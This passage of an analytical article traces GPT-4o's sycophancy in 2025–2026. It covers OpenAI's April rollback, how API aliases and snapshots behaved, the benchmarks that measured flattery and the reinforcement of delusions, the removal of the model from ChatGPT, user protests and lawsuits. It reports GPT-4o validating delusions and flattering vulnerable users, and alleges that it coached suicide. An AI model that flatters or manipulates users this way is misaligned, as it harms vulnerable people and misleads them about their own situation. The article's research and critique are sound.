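They also report that OpenAI didn't go further back because the March update had improved the model's mathematics, science and coding. The company was willing to accept some sycophancy to keep those gains. That may have been a reasonable choice, but OpenAI didn't disclose it in its two posts. The posts describe the restored version as more balanced than the one withdrawn, which is probably true, but don't mention that it still had a milder form of the same flaw.

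### What API customers received

The effect on API customers depended on the model name in their requests. The alias chatgpt-4o-latest had pointed to the latest GPT-4o model in ChatGPT since August 15, 2024, when OpenAI's changelog introduced it. Customers who called a dated snapshot stayed on that snapshot throughout.

| Route to GPT-4o | Before April 24 | At the end of the rollout | After the rollback |
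|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | March 2025 version | April 2025 version | March 2025 version |
| chatgpt-4o-latest | March 2025 version | Probably the April 2025 version | Probably the March 2025 version |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | November 2024 version | November 2024 version | November 2024 version |

OpenAI never recorded what happened to the chatgpt-4o-latest alias that week. In its release note for the March update, OpenAI wrote that the new version was available as the alias's newest snapshot, but the April note does not mention the API. The changelog has no entry for the April update or its removal. On April 26, The Decoder wrote that the alias still pointed to the most recent ChatGPT model, which matches OpenAI's definition of it. OpenAI may have moved the alias a little later than the app, and the alias's users may have missed some or all of the episode.

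If the alias did move, its users had less protection than ChatGPT users. The emergency change of April 27 was to ChatGPT's system prompt, so a firm whose chatbot ran on chatgpt-4o-latest would have had to wait for the rollback. A firm that relied on the changelog would not have known that its model had changed twice in a week.

OpenAI appears never to have sold the April version as a dated snapshot. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* calls it gpt-4o-2025-04-25, but that name is not in the changelog, which lists no general-purpose GPT-4o snapshot after November 2024. This made the recall much simpler, because the flawed version was available only through names that OpenAI could point elsewhere, and no customer could stay on it once OpenAI decided to remove it. If OpenAI had released it under a dated name, customers could have pinned it, and the six months' notice OpenAI now promises would have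 run until late October 2025 unless the company invoked its safety exception.

The March version had no dated name either. OpenAI had planned to bring its improvements to a dated API model "in the coming weeks", but had not done so when the April update came out. On April 14, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1, a separate series that The Decoder described as the steadier option for developers. Customers who wanted the March version of GPT-4o itself had to use the alias and accept later updates, because there was no dated version they could pin to avoid them.

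OpenAI has since handled some other aliases better. In January 2026, it pointed the names of several audio models and its video model, Sora 2, to newer snapshots. Each time, it gave customers the dated name to use if they still needed the previous version.

Customers who had pinned the November 2024 snapshot avoided the April flaw, but their model still showed some sycophancy. Researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford built a benchmark called Elephant to measure social sycophancy, their term for how far a model goes to protect a user's self-image. According to VentureBeat, they gave models open-ended requests for personal advice and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They checked the responses for five behaviors, including validating emotions without any criticism and telling people they were morally right when they were not.

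Every model the researchers tested was more sycophantic than humans, and GPT-4o had some of the highest rates. Myra Cheng, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that they had used GPT-4o through the API, which ran a late-2024 version that predated the flawed update. That description fits gpt-4o-2024-11-20, although Cheng did not name a snapshot. Pinning had kept out the unusually bad version, but the older version it preserved was also sycophantic, though less conspicuously.

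### How sycophantic the restored version was

Adler took up this question on May 8, nine days after the rollback, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025). He had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to persuade people to vote a certain way. He thought the company should definitely have tested for sycophancy, but he also asked what such tests would have shown and whether the restored ChatGPT was any better.

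OpenAI could have answered by running the March and April versions through the same test and publishing both scores, but neither of its posts includes such a comparison. Three months later, it did publish figures in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the model that replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default. They compare GPT-5 with what the company calls the most recent GPT-4o model. This was probably the restored March version, because the release notes list no new GPT-4o model after the rollback and record only one later change, on May 12, to instructions about generating images.

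The first comparison used a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and might draw out a sycophantic answer. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. The second comparison used real conversations from early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

These figures show that the restored version had a lot of room for improvement. They don't measure how much the rollback achieved, because the comparison leaves out the April version. OpenAI also designed and ran the tests and had a new product to promote, so independent evidence is valuable.

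In the most detailed study, *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both ChatGPT and the API. They wrote 14 opening messages involving conspiracy theories, signs of psychosis or mania, and pseudoscience. Another model, Kimi K2, then played the user for 20 turns. Running each opening message on both models, through both ChatGPT and the API, produced 56 conversations and 1,120 replies. Two research assistants graded every reply for four harmful behaviours, including sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, and four helpful ones, such as pushing back or referring the user to outside help, rating the strength of each from 1 to 3.

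In ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per turn as GPT-5. This is close to the ratio in OpenAI's own tests, though the two studies measured different things. GPT-5 was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API alias chatgpt-4o-latest as it did in ChatGPT, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. Kirgis and colleagues assumed that the weights were the same, because OpenAI's documentation describes the alias as a way to evaluate the model in the app. If so, the difference came from what surrounds the model in ChatGPT, such as its system prompt and filters. A rollback that gives API customers the same weights as the app does not necessarily give them the same behaviour. GPT-5 showed somewhat more harmful behaviour in the app than in the API, but the difference was smaller than for GPT-4o.

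Fourteen scenarios is a small sample, and the researchers chose them to provoke bad behaviour, so the results don't indicate how often it occurs in ordinary use. The two graders agreed only moderately (their scores for individual behaviours had a correlation of 0.41), although the main findings held with either grader. The study also identifies GPT-4o by its alias, not by a dated snapshot. The release notes suggest that the alias still pointed to the March version when the tests took place, after GPT-5 came out, but OpenAI could have changed it without an announcement. Such a change may explain the reversal that Kirgis and colleagues found in the GPT-5 alias.

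The study grew out of Spiral-Bench, an earlier test by Sam Paech, who also co-authored the study. Spiral-Bench runs 30 simulated conversations of 20 turns and gives each model a safety score from 0 to 100, according to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*. GPT-5 scored 87. Paech called GPT-4o a "glazer" for telling a user, "You're not crazy. You're not paranoid. You're awake." GPT-5 also judged the test, so it graded its own answers, a weakness that the human graders in the later study helped to address. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet did worse than GPT-4o, so the restored version was not unusually bad by the standards of the time.

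### Testing an old version before restoring it

A rollback restores an old version along with the faults its provider had not yet noticed or fixed. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process until after the incident, so the March version had launched without one. It had gone through the same kinds of checks that missed the problem in April. Its time in service was evidence that it worked reliably, but not that it was honest with its users.

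A rollback also removes whatever the newer version did better. OpenAI had said the April update improved how GPT-4o solved scientific and technical problems and when it saved memories, and the rollback removed both improvements. Rolling back would do more harm if an update had fixed a security weakness or stopped the model from giving dangerous advice, because restoring the old weights would also restore the old behaviour.

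The provider may also have changed the software around a model while the old version was out of use. An app's prompt, memory and search tools all affect its answers, so if any of them changed, the restored model runs in a combination that nobody has tested. This was probably a minor concern for GPT-4o, which had been out of use for only a few days, but a provider that brought back a year-old model would have to take it more seriously.

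An old version needs much the same testing as a new release. OpenAI could have run the April, March and January versions through the same sycophancy test and checked how much ability it would lose with each step back. It could also have told users about the faults that remained. Its April 29 note on the rollback lists no known limitations for the version it was restoring, though on May 2 it promised to list them when it announced updates.

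It was sensible for OpenAI to switch back to the March version within a day. A model that encourages someone to starve themselves should not stay in service while its provider runs a week of evaluations. The March version was ready to use and had served ChatGPT's users for about four weeks, so OpenAI had a fair idea of its faults, which were milder. Training a corrected model would have taken longer and could have introduced new problems, as the April update had.

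Going further back would not clearly have been better either. The Elephant results suggest that GPT-4o was already among the more sycophantic models in late 2024, so restoring the November version might have undone the improvements from two updates without solving the problem. Nobody has published a test that directly compares the November, March and April versions, so it is unclear how much sycophancy each update added.

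This argument justifies OpenAI's April 27 decision but is a weaker reason for leaving the March version in place. GPT-5 did not replace that version as the default until August 7, about 100 days after the rollback, while the April version had been in full use for about four days. If usage was steady, the restored version would have given as many harmful answers in total as the April version even if it gave them only one twenty-fifth as often. The real ratio is unknown, but the published measurements give no sign that it was near that low.

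There is evidence that people were harmed during this period, but it does not show how much the restored version contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT in 2025. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The report does not sort the cases by model version. At least one of those who died, the California teenager Adam Raine, had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, before the rollback.

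In the meantime, OpenAI's staff sped up their work on sycophancy tests, and in June its head of safety systems briefed colleagues on making ChatGPT safer for vulnerable users. But the company had no deadline for replacing a version that its chief executive had publicly called too sycophantic. A provider can reasonably restore an old model before testing it, as long as it runs the tests within days and is prepared to withdraw that model too if the results are bad.

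## The removal, return and second removal of GPT-4o in ChatGPT

When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, it also removed GPT-4o from the menu where paying users choose a model. Those users protested, and OpenAI restored their access within about two days. It permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026.

OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another 190 days because some people were attached to it, not because of pinning. OpenAI does not promise ChatGPT users six months' notice, and removing a model from its own app doesn't break any customer's code.

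### The first removal and its reversal

OpenAI presented GPT-5 as its most advanced model and did not warn users that it would remove GPT-4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a study of the protest that followed, reports that the company asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

Many who objected had little use for GPT-5's strengths. Willison quoted a user who relied on GPT-4o for creative collaboration, roleplay and "emotional nuance" and did not need a professional coding model. Others saw GPT-4o as a friend. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which gathered comments in Japanese and English, includes one from a Japanese user who had cried all morning and wanted the earlier model back.

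Altman replied on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o". He said OpenAI would keep the model for paying users and watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Free users did not get it back. Subscribers, who paid at least $20 a month, had to select it in a submenu for each new chat, according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima.

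OpenAI explained the reversal more fully five months later, saying that some subscribers had told it they needed more time to move tasks such as brainstorming to a new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

The reversal was in effect a rollback users had demanded, and it restored a model that OpenAI's own tests had found far more sycophantic than GPT-5. GPT-4o was already available again later in August when, as Wu notes, OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over the older model.

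OpenAI did not restore GPT-4o as the default, so most conversations stayed on the less sycophantic model. Only people who liked GPT-4o enough to pay for it and select it every time kept using it. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* predicted that OpenAI would make slower, more considered changes to a product with 700 million weekly users.

### Routing sensitive conversations to another model

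OpenAI next moved to limit which conversations GPT-4o handled. In September 2025, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI said that in its tests, such models followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

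ChatGPT already had a router that chose between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model according to the conversation. OpenAI then began testing a change that made the router also check for signs of acute distress. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed the test on September 27, after users had noticed unexpected changes in GPT-4o's answers. In the statement, which Willison (2025) republished, he said that the router decided message by message and that any switch was temporary. A user who had chosen GPT-4o could therefore get one reply from GPT-5 and the next from GPT-4o.

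Turley said ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, but users objected to having to ask. According to #Keep4o Community (2026), a case file by the campaign to save the model, the screen could still show "ChatGPT 4o" while another model was answering. Subscribers also complained that OpenAI was overriding a choice of model they had paid for, and that the tone changed when they most wanted a familiar response.

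The campaign says the router reacted to almost any personal language, or to users addressing the model as a character. This is hard to check because OpenAI did not publish the router's criteria. The company's announcement gave acute distress as an example, but Turley later referred to the much wider category of "sensitive and emotional topics". The campaign also says Altman admitted in October that the routing had been too restrictive.

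Unlike retirement, routing can protect people who have deliberately chosen a flawed model without taking the model away from everyone else. But it depends on detecting the right conversations. A user may be delighted when a chatbot convinces them that they have made a great mathematical discovery, so a router triggered by signs of distress would miss that conversation. A broader trigger would catch more of these conversations but also interrupt more people who were in no danger.

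### The second removal

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. Its main reasons were that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had the improvements GPT-4o's users had asked for, including better support for creative work and settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026). The company added that retiring older models would let it concentrate on the ones most people used.

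Neither reason concerns safety. However, To Vima cites people briefed on the decision as saying that officials inside the company gave safety as part of the reason for dropping GPT-4o. The officials said they had found its potential for harm difficult to contain and wanted to move users to safer alternatives. If so, the removal was partly a safety recall that OpenAI announced as a routine retirement. This account also suggests that OpenAI did not think routing had solved the problem. Providers' published retirement lists may therefore understate how often models are retired partly for safety reasons.

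ChatGPT users got 15 days' notice, about the minimum that OpenAI promises API developers for preview models. But according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose) until April 3, 64 days after the announcement. OpenAI made no changes to the API at that time.

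Old conversations remained in users' accounts, but newer models answered any further messages. OpenAI's advice for people upset by the change, *What to expect when models change*, acknowledges that losing a familiar model can be disappointing, especially for someone who relied on it in stressful moments, and directs readers who need help to the crisis support in ChatGPT.

### How many people still used GPT-4o

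OpenAI did not say how many people its 0.1% represented. The widely repeated figure of 800,000 is an outside estimate, calculated as 0.1% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users. It applies a daily share to a weekly total, so it probably overstates how many people used GPT-4o on a given day.

Quiroz-Gutierrez estimated 100,000 by assuming that ChatGPT had 100 million daily users, and the Wall Street Journal wrote that the share could amount to hundreds of thousands. The estimates differ because nobody outside OpenAI knew how many people used ChatGPT each day. Even an exact daily figure would leave out people who used GPT-4o only a few times a week.

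In a press release, the #keep4o community (2026) called the 0.1% figure a product of "denominator inflation", because most of the users counted were on the free plan and could not select GPT-4o. This is a reasonable point. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could have chosen the model. Having to select GPT-4o again for each chat would also have reduced its use.

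GPT-4o's low share of use means it was producing few of ChatGPT's sycophantic answers by then, but it could still have been causing a larger share of the harm. The remaining users had sought out the model, often for its emotional style, and some of them may have been unusually vulnerable to its sycophancy.

### Who protested, and why

The most careful study of the first protest is *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 381 accounts on X, dated August 6 to 14, 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked it for ten themes.

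About 27% of the posts expressed relational attachment, for example by describing GPT-4o as a friend or mourning its loss. About 13% expressed instrumental dependency, meaning that the writer had built work or creative routines around the model. Both appeared in 6% of posts. One user who had given their companion a name wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another, who had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business, called its sudden removal a huge blow.

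These percentages are shares of all posts, and nearly 59% of posts fitted none of the ten themes. Among the posts that fitted at least one, about two thirds expressed attachment and just under a third expressed dependence on GPT-4o for work. Neither set of figures describes GPT-4o's users in general, because the sample covers nine days on one platform and the average account contributed almost four posts. Lai also points out that people write such posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief or anger.

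Lai also tested whether anger at losing a choice was associated with demands for rights. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights or consent, compared with 14.9% of the others. The rate was 51.6% among posts that used words such as "forced", but that is only 16 of 31 posts. Lai treats the result as suggestive and does not claim causation. The campaign was much less cautious in its press release, where it claimed that the study proves the revolt was "mathematically predictable".

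Wu covers a longer period and more languages, with 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the February removal, at a higher level than in August. Wu defined the categories and used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts into them.

About 40% of the posts with enough text to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. The table shows how common each reason was among those posts, each of which could count towards two categories.

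| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its responses | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.3% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalised support and shared working history | 11.4% |

Attachment is again the most common reason, but it does not dominate. When users made specific demands, they asked for accountability from OpenAI slightly more often than for access to the model. About a fifth of the posts with demands opposed routing and similar interventions, and only 1% sought compensation or other redress.

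Wu's results are provisional. So far, only the classification of reasons has been checked, using 200 posts and one human coder. The campaign's case file, dated May 2026, also reports an analysis of 61,846 posts from the same months, with somewhat different counts. Wu's data may therefore not be independent of the campaign, and the differing counts suggest the results depend on how posts are classified.

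### Grief and harm after a removal

Some researchers interpret the protest mainly as grief. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes it as a reaction to a broken attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. That seems too sweeping, because many posts cited working routines, response quality or fairness.

The loss can also be hard to accept because it is incomplete. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) applies the idea of ambiguous loss, a term from grief psychology for a loss with no clear ending. A person may feel that a companion has died even though the service still works. GPT-4o's users were in this position after February 13, when they could reopen an old conversation and get a reply from a different model.

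The best quantitative evidence concerns AI companions more broadly. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 cases in which a company changed, restricted or shut down an AI that people used for companionship. For 19 of these, the researchers analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used classifiers to estimate how many of each day's posts expressed anxiety, stress, suicidal feelings and other distress, and used three unrelated forums, including one about films, to account for wider trends.

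Immediately after an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%, while the odds rose by 5.8% for stress and 11.5% for suicidal expression. The increase in suicidal expression was larger when the change removed something the relationship depended on. Do and colleagues count the removal of GPT-4o as such a change, but not the sycophantic April update, because users still had the same model.

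These results pool 19 events and give no separate estimate for GPT-4o's removal. The 95% interval for suicidal expression includes a small decrease. The selection favoured events that had provoked visible complaints, which would tend to exaggerate the effect. The classifiers measure users' language rather than their health, and they could misclassify some posts, for example if users wrote about OpenAI "killing" a model.

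No published study appears to have followed GPT-4o users from before the February removal to after it, so it is unknown how many deaths or hospital admissions, if any, the removal led to or prevented.

The evidence on how to withdraw a model is better. Do and colleagues found that loneliness rose more when companies gave users no practical help with the transition, such as conversation exports or temporary access to the old version. They also cite an experiment in which people felt less loss if they were warned before an AI interaction ended. OpenAI gave no warning in August and two weeks' warning in February. It announced routing in advance, but Do and colleagues judged that users still weren't adequately informed before it took effect.

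### The case for keeping GPT-4o

Users' strongest personal argument for keeping GPT-4o is that it helped them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt and later helped him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, said her AI persona had made her more confident, and she feared that removing GPT-4o could lead to suicides. More than 20,000 people signed petitions to keep it.

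Others valued it as a tool. They had learned how to prompt it and built routines around its style, much as API customers do with a pinned version. OpenAI said the newer models were better, but that did not help users whose prompts and routines no longer produced the same results.

Some autistic and disabled users said GPT-4o helped them organise their thoughts or prepare for conversations with other people. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that neurodivergent or socially isolated people could benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. Johnson added that healthy users might be fine without GPT-4o, but that those most attached to it might grieve as they would for a friend.

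The campaign offers its own survey as proof of these benefits. Its case file reports 645 respondents, of whom 75% said their human relationships had improved while they had stable access to GPT-4o. Among users with health conditions or disabilities who had tried to replace GPT-4o, 95% said other models could not replace it. The campaign compares the effect on users' lives with that of antidepressants. The survey is advocacy and cannot support such a claim, because respondents were mostly recalling their own experiences, many had a stake in the outcome, and there was no comparison with similar people who used another model or none.

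Users also accused OpenAI of breaking promises. According to the campaign, Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o" and would give plenty of notice if that changed. The Journal reported that Altman promised at the same event to keep the model available to paying adults "at least for now", which is not a permanent commitment. The complaint about notice is stronger, because OpenAI gave 15 days, which few people would consider plenty.

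Comments by some OpenAI employees made matters worse. In November 2025, a member of the technical staff who posts as roon wrote on X, "4o is an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon". The campaign asked for an apology for this and similar remarks.

The campaign's main demand was the right to choose. It wanted OpenAI to restore GPT-4o or publish its weights so that others could run it, and it later proposed a paid "legacy tier" with daily limits on use. As a precedent, it cited Anthropic's decision to keep Claude Opus 3 available. Under the proposal, OpenAI would never update the model, which would give ordinary users something close to pinning and preserve GPT-4o's sycophancy along with everything they liked about it.

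### The case for removing it, and the lawsuits

Critics say the warmth that users valued also made GPT-4o dangerous. Munmun De Choudhury, a Georgia Tech professor who sits on OpenAI's well-being council, told the Journal that the model was very sycophantic and kept many people "glued to it". The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, has collected 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions and says most involve GPT-4o. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, called the model's retirement overdue.

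The group's count supports a link but cannot show that GPT-4o was worse than other models. Wu calculates that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 451 days, so it would probably appear in most cases from that period even if every chatbot were equally risky. The tests that compared it directly with GPT-5 are better evidence that it was riskier.

Several families and former users have sued OpenAI. The Japanese site 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう (roughly, "let's remember who did what") lists seven suits from November 6, 2025, citing the Associated Press. They concern six adults and a teenager, four of whom died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. In a suit filed in January 2026, a mother alleges that GPT-4o coached her son towards suicide.

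A California judge consolidated 13 suits shortly before the model's removal, and more followed. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes a claim by a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three further cases, one over the death of a 15-year-old. By December 1 there were 33 coordinated suits, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Focal News, 2026).

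Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares many of their claims to those that states had recently settled with Meta. These suits appear to concern ChatGPT in general more than any one model.

All these claims remain allegations. OpenAI has called the cases heartbreaking and says it continues to train ChatGPT to recognise distress. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports that the San Francisco court has yet to decide whether the law can hold the company responsible.

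Lawyers for the plaintiffs say the lawsuits pushed OpenAI to remove GPT-4o. Jay Edelson, who represents some of the plaintiffs, said the company should have acted sooner. The litigation may well have influenced the decision, but the Journal reported no court order to withdraw the model and no demand for one from the plaintiffs.

### Whether attachment is evidence of benefit

Users' attachment to GPT-4o is, on its own, weak evidence that the model was good for them. People would probably become attached to a model that helped them through a crisis, but they might become just as attached to one that agreed with everything they said. With the April update, OpenAI had already mistaken users' approval for a sign that the model had improved.

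People's own accounts of benefit deserve more weight than a thumbs-up because they describe specific changes in people's lives. But they leave out anyone who died, and someone with a delusion may sincerely believe that the chatbot is helping. The Human Line Project's cases have the opposite bias, since people whom GPT-4o helped have no reason to contact a victims' group. Neither collection can show how common benefit or harm was.

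Critics can also take their argument too far. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment a safety concern. This is a real risk for any provider trying to correct a flaw. But if every defence of a model counts as a symptom of attachment, no user could give evidence in its favour. People who had built working routines around GPT-4o had an ordinary, healthy reason to object.

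Outcomes that don't depend on users' opinion of the model would be better evidence. Researchers could have randomly assigned willing GPT-4o users to keep using it or switch to an equally warm but less sycophantic model, then compared their mental health and contact with other people some months later. OpenAI had six months between the two removals to run such a trial and has not published one.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o probably reflected both its benefits and its flaws, in proportions that varied from person to person. Altman came close to saying this in October 2025, when he described GPT-4o as a model that some users loved and that had harmed others.

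Attachment, whatever its source, is much better evidence that a sudden removal will hurt people. It also makes delaying the removal harmful. Research on users of the companion app Replika, which Wu reviews, found that relationships with chatbots generally form gradually through continued use. OpenAI's leaders knew by the end of April 2025 that GPT-4o was too sycophantic, and each further month that it remained the default gave more people time to grow attached to it.

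## GPT-4o in the API after ChatGPT dropped it

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but kept it in the API, where developers could still call three dated snapshots, from May, August and November 2024. The August and November snapshots are due to shut down on January 14, 2027, 335 days after the removal from ChatGPT. Microsoft plans to run some customised versions until October 2027.

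The three snapshots are all older than the version ChatGPT last served. They may be less sycophantic than that version, but nobody has published a direct comparison. These dates are therefore only partial evidence that businesses could still buy, for another 11 months, a model too sycophantic for ChatGPT.

### Where GPT-4o remained available

The table covers text versions of GPT-4o, but not the smaller GPT-4o mini or the audio and transcription models with "4o" in their names. The API dates come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* page and later updates to it. The Azure dates come from the retirement schedule Microsoft published in June 2026 and from KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027*, a news report based on the schedule as it stood on December 6.

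| Route to GPT-4o | Actual or planned end | Days after February 13, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest alias | February 17, 2026 | 4 |
| Azure, May and August 2024 snapshots on standard deployments | March 31, 2026 | 46 |
| Custom GPTs on ChatGPT's business, enterprise and education plans | April 3, 2026 | 49 |
| OpenAI API, search preview | July 23, 2026 | 160 |
| Azure, August 2024 snapshot on other deployments and November 2024 snapshot | October 1, 2026, but possibly postponed | 230 or more |
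| OpenAI API, May 2024 snapshot | October 23, 2026 | 252 |
| OpenAI API, August and November 2024 snapshots and fine-tuned versions | January 14, 2027 | 335 |
| Azure, May 2024 snapshot on other deployments | January 14, 2027 | 335 |
| Azure, fine-tuned versions of the August 2024 snapshot | October 1, 2027 | 595 |
| Dedicated capacity from OpenAI | By private arrangement | No published limit |

The August and November snapshots will outlast GPT-4o in ChatGPT by 335 days, and the notice period accounts for only 92 of them. For the other 243 days after the ChatGPT removal, OpenAI had not yet told API customers that these snapshots would go. If it had given six months' notice on February 13, both would have shut down on August 13, five months earlier than now planned. The delay therefore came mostly from OpenAI's choice to keep selling the model, and less from its deprecation rules.

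### The alias that followed ChatGPT

The chatgpt-4o-latest alias was the API's closest match to the GPT-4o in ChatGPT. On November 18, 2025, OpenAI announced that it would retire the alias, giving developers 91 days' notice, compared with 15 for ChatGPT users. VentureBeat wrote at the time that the announcement raised questions about how long GPT-4o would stay in consumer products. OpenAI recommended gpt-5.1-chat-latest as a replacement but shut that down on July 23, 2026, so developers who had followed the recommendation had to move again after about five months.

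In *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant pointed out that three older, dated snapshots of GPT-4o were still available, with higher usage limits than the alias. Another replied that the snapshots did not behave like the alias, and that many people had built their software around the alias's behaviour because it followed ChatGPT.

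After OpenAI removed the alias, the version ChatGPT last served was probably available only in the custom GPTs of organisations on business, enterprise and education plans. OpenAI kept GPT-4o running there until April 3 but did not say which version. If it was the same version, it remained available for 49 days after its removal from the main app, and the public could use it for only the first four of those days.

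### Microsoft's changing dates

Microsoft postponed GPT-4o's retirement on Azure several times. In March 2025, a customer quoted a date of no earlier than June 30, 2025 for the May 2024 snapshot (Zhai, 2025, *Clarification on GPT-4o (2024-05-13) Model Retirement Date*). A later notice, which another customer reproduced in *Replacement Models for Retired Models supporting Assistant API*, gave March 31, 2026 for the May and August snapshots. Microsoft kept that date for standard deployments but moved it to October 1 for deployments that reserve capacity or spread requests across several regions.

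Customers found this confusing. In *Azure OpenAI gpt40 auto-upgrade and retirement*, Shah (2026) asked whether a deployment that spread requests across regions would be upgraded in March or left alone until October. A Microsoft moderator explained the upgrade settings but didn't confirm either date. The software company Kore.ai told its customers in *Action Required* that they could stay on GPT-4o by switching to the November 2024 snapshot.

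Microsoft also postponed the October 1 date. On September 7, news.baeke.info (2026) reported that Microsoft's schedule still listed October 1 for the May 2024 snapshot, but by December 6 the schedule listed January 14, 2027. That is more than 18 months after the date Zhai quoted. Microsoft says its retirement dates "aren't extendable", which evidently means that customers can't get extensions, since Microsoft can postpone a date for everyone.

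If Microsoft keeps to the new date, the May snapshot will run on Azure for 83 days after its shutdown on OpenAI's own API. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported that this shutdown went ahead on October 23. Microsoft limits the snapshot to existing customers, meaning Azure subscriptions that have already deployed that version.

The August and November snapshots on Azure are not among the models that KBY Technologies found due to retire between December 7 and January 31, so Microsoft must have either retired them already or postponed their retirement until February or later, but it is unclear which. According to the schedule Microsoft published in May, the November snapshot was also due to retire from Azure's separate service for the US government on October 1, with GPT-4.1 as its replacement.

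### Three months' notice instead of six

On October 14, OpenAI gave customers of the August and November GPT-4o snapshots, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini three months' notice instead of the promised six, which would have kept these models running until April 14, 2027. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed out the discrepancy within a week and noted that OpenAI had given no reason.

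The six-month promise was already on OpenAI's deprecations page in early August, before the shorter notice. OpenAI had also followed it for an earlier snapshot of the same model. On April 22, it announced the May 2024 version's shutdown six months ahead. On October 1, two weeks before the shorter notice, it gave GPT-5.1 customers six months.

The date also doesn't look like a mistake that OpenAI later corrected. OpenAI's page still listed January 14 in mid-November, and Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) gave the same date on December 4. OpenAI revised its notice rules between August and November, but the only change was to add image-generation models to the group that gets three months' notice. The notice period for general text models stayed at six months.

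OpenAI may have invoked its safety exception, but GPT-4o's sycophancy would not explain why OpenAI treated GPT-4.1 and two smaller models the same way. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the day of the notice, but no evidence connects the two events. OpenAI also removed GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT that day, which makes a general retirement of older models at least as plausible an explanation.

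OpenAI may have chosen January so that it could close its fine-tuning service and the service's base models together. It will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs on January 6, eight days before the shutdown. In July, a developer listed OpenAI's remaining models in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* and marked only four as open to fine-tuning: the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. All four are in the October notice. Wanting to close everything together would not entitle OpenAI to give less notice than it had promised.

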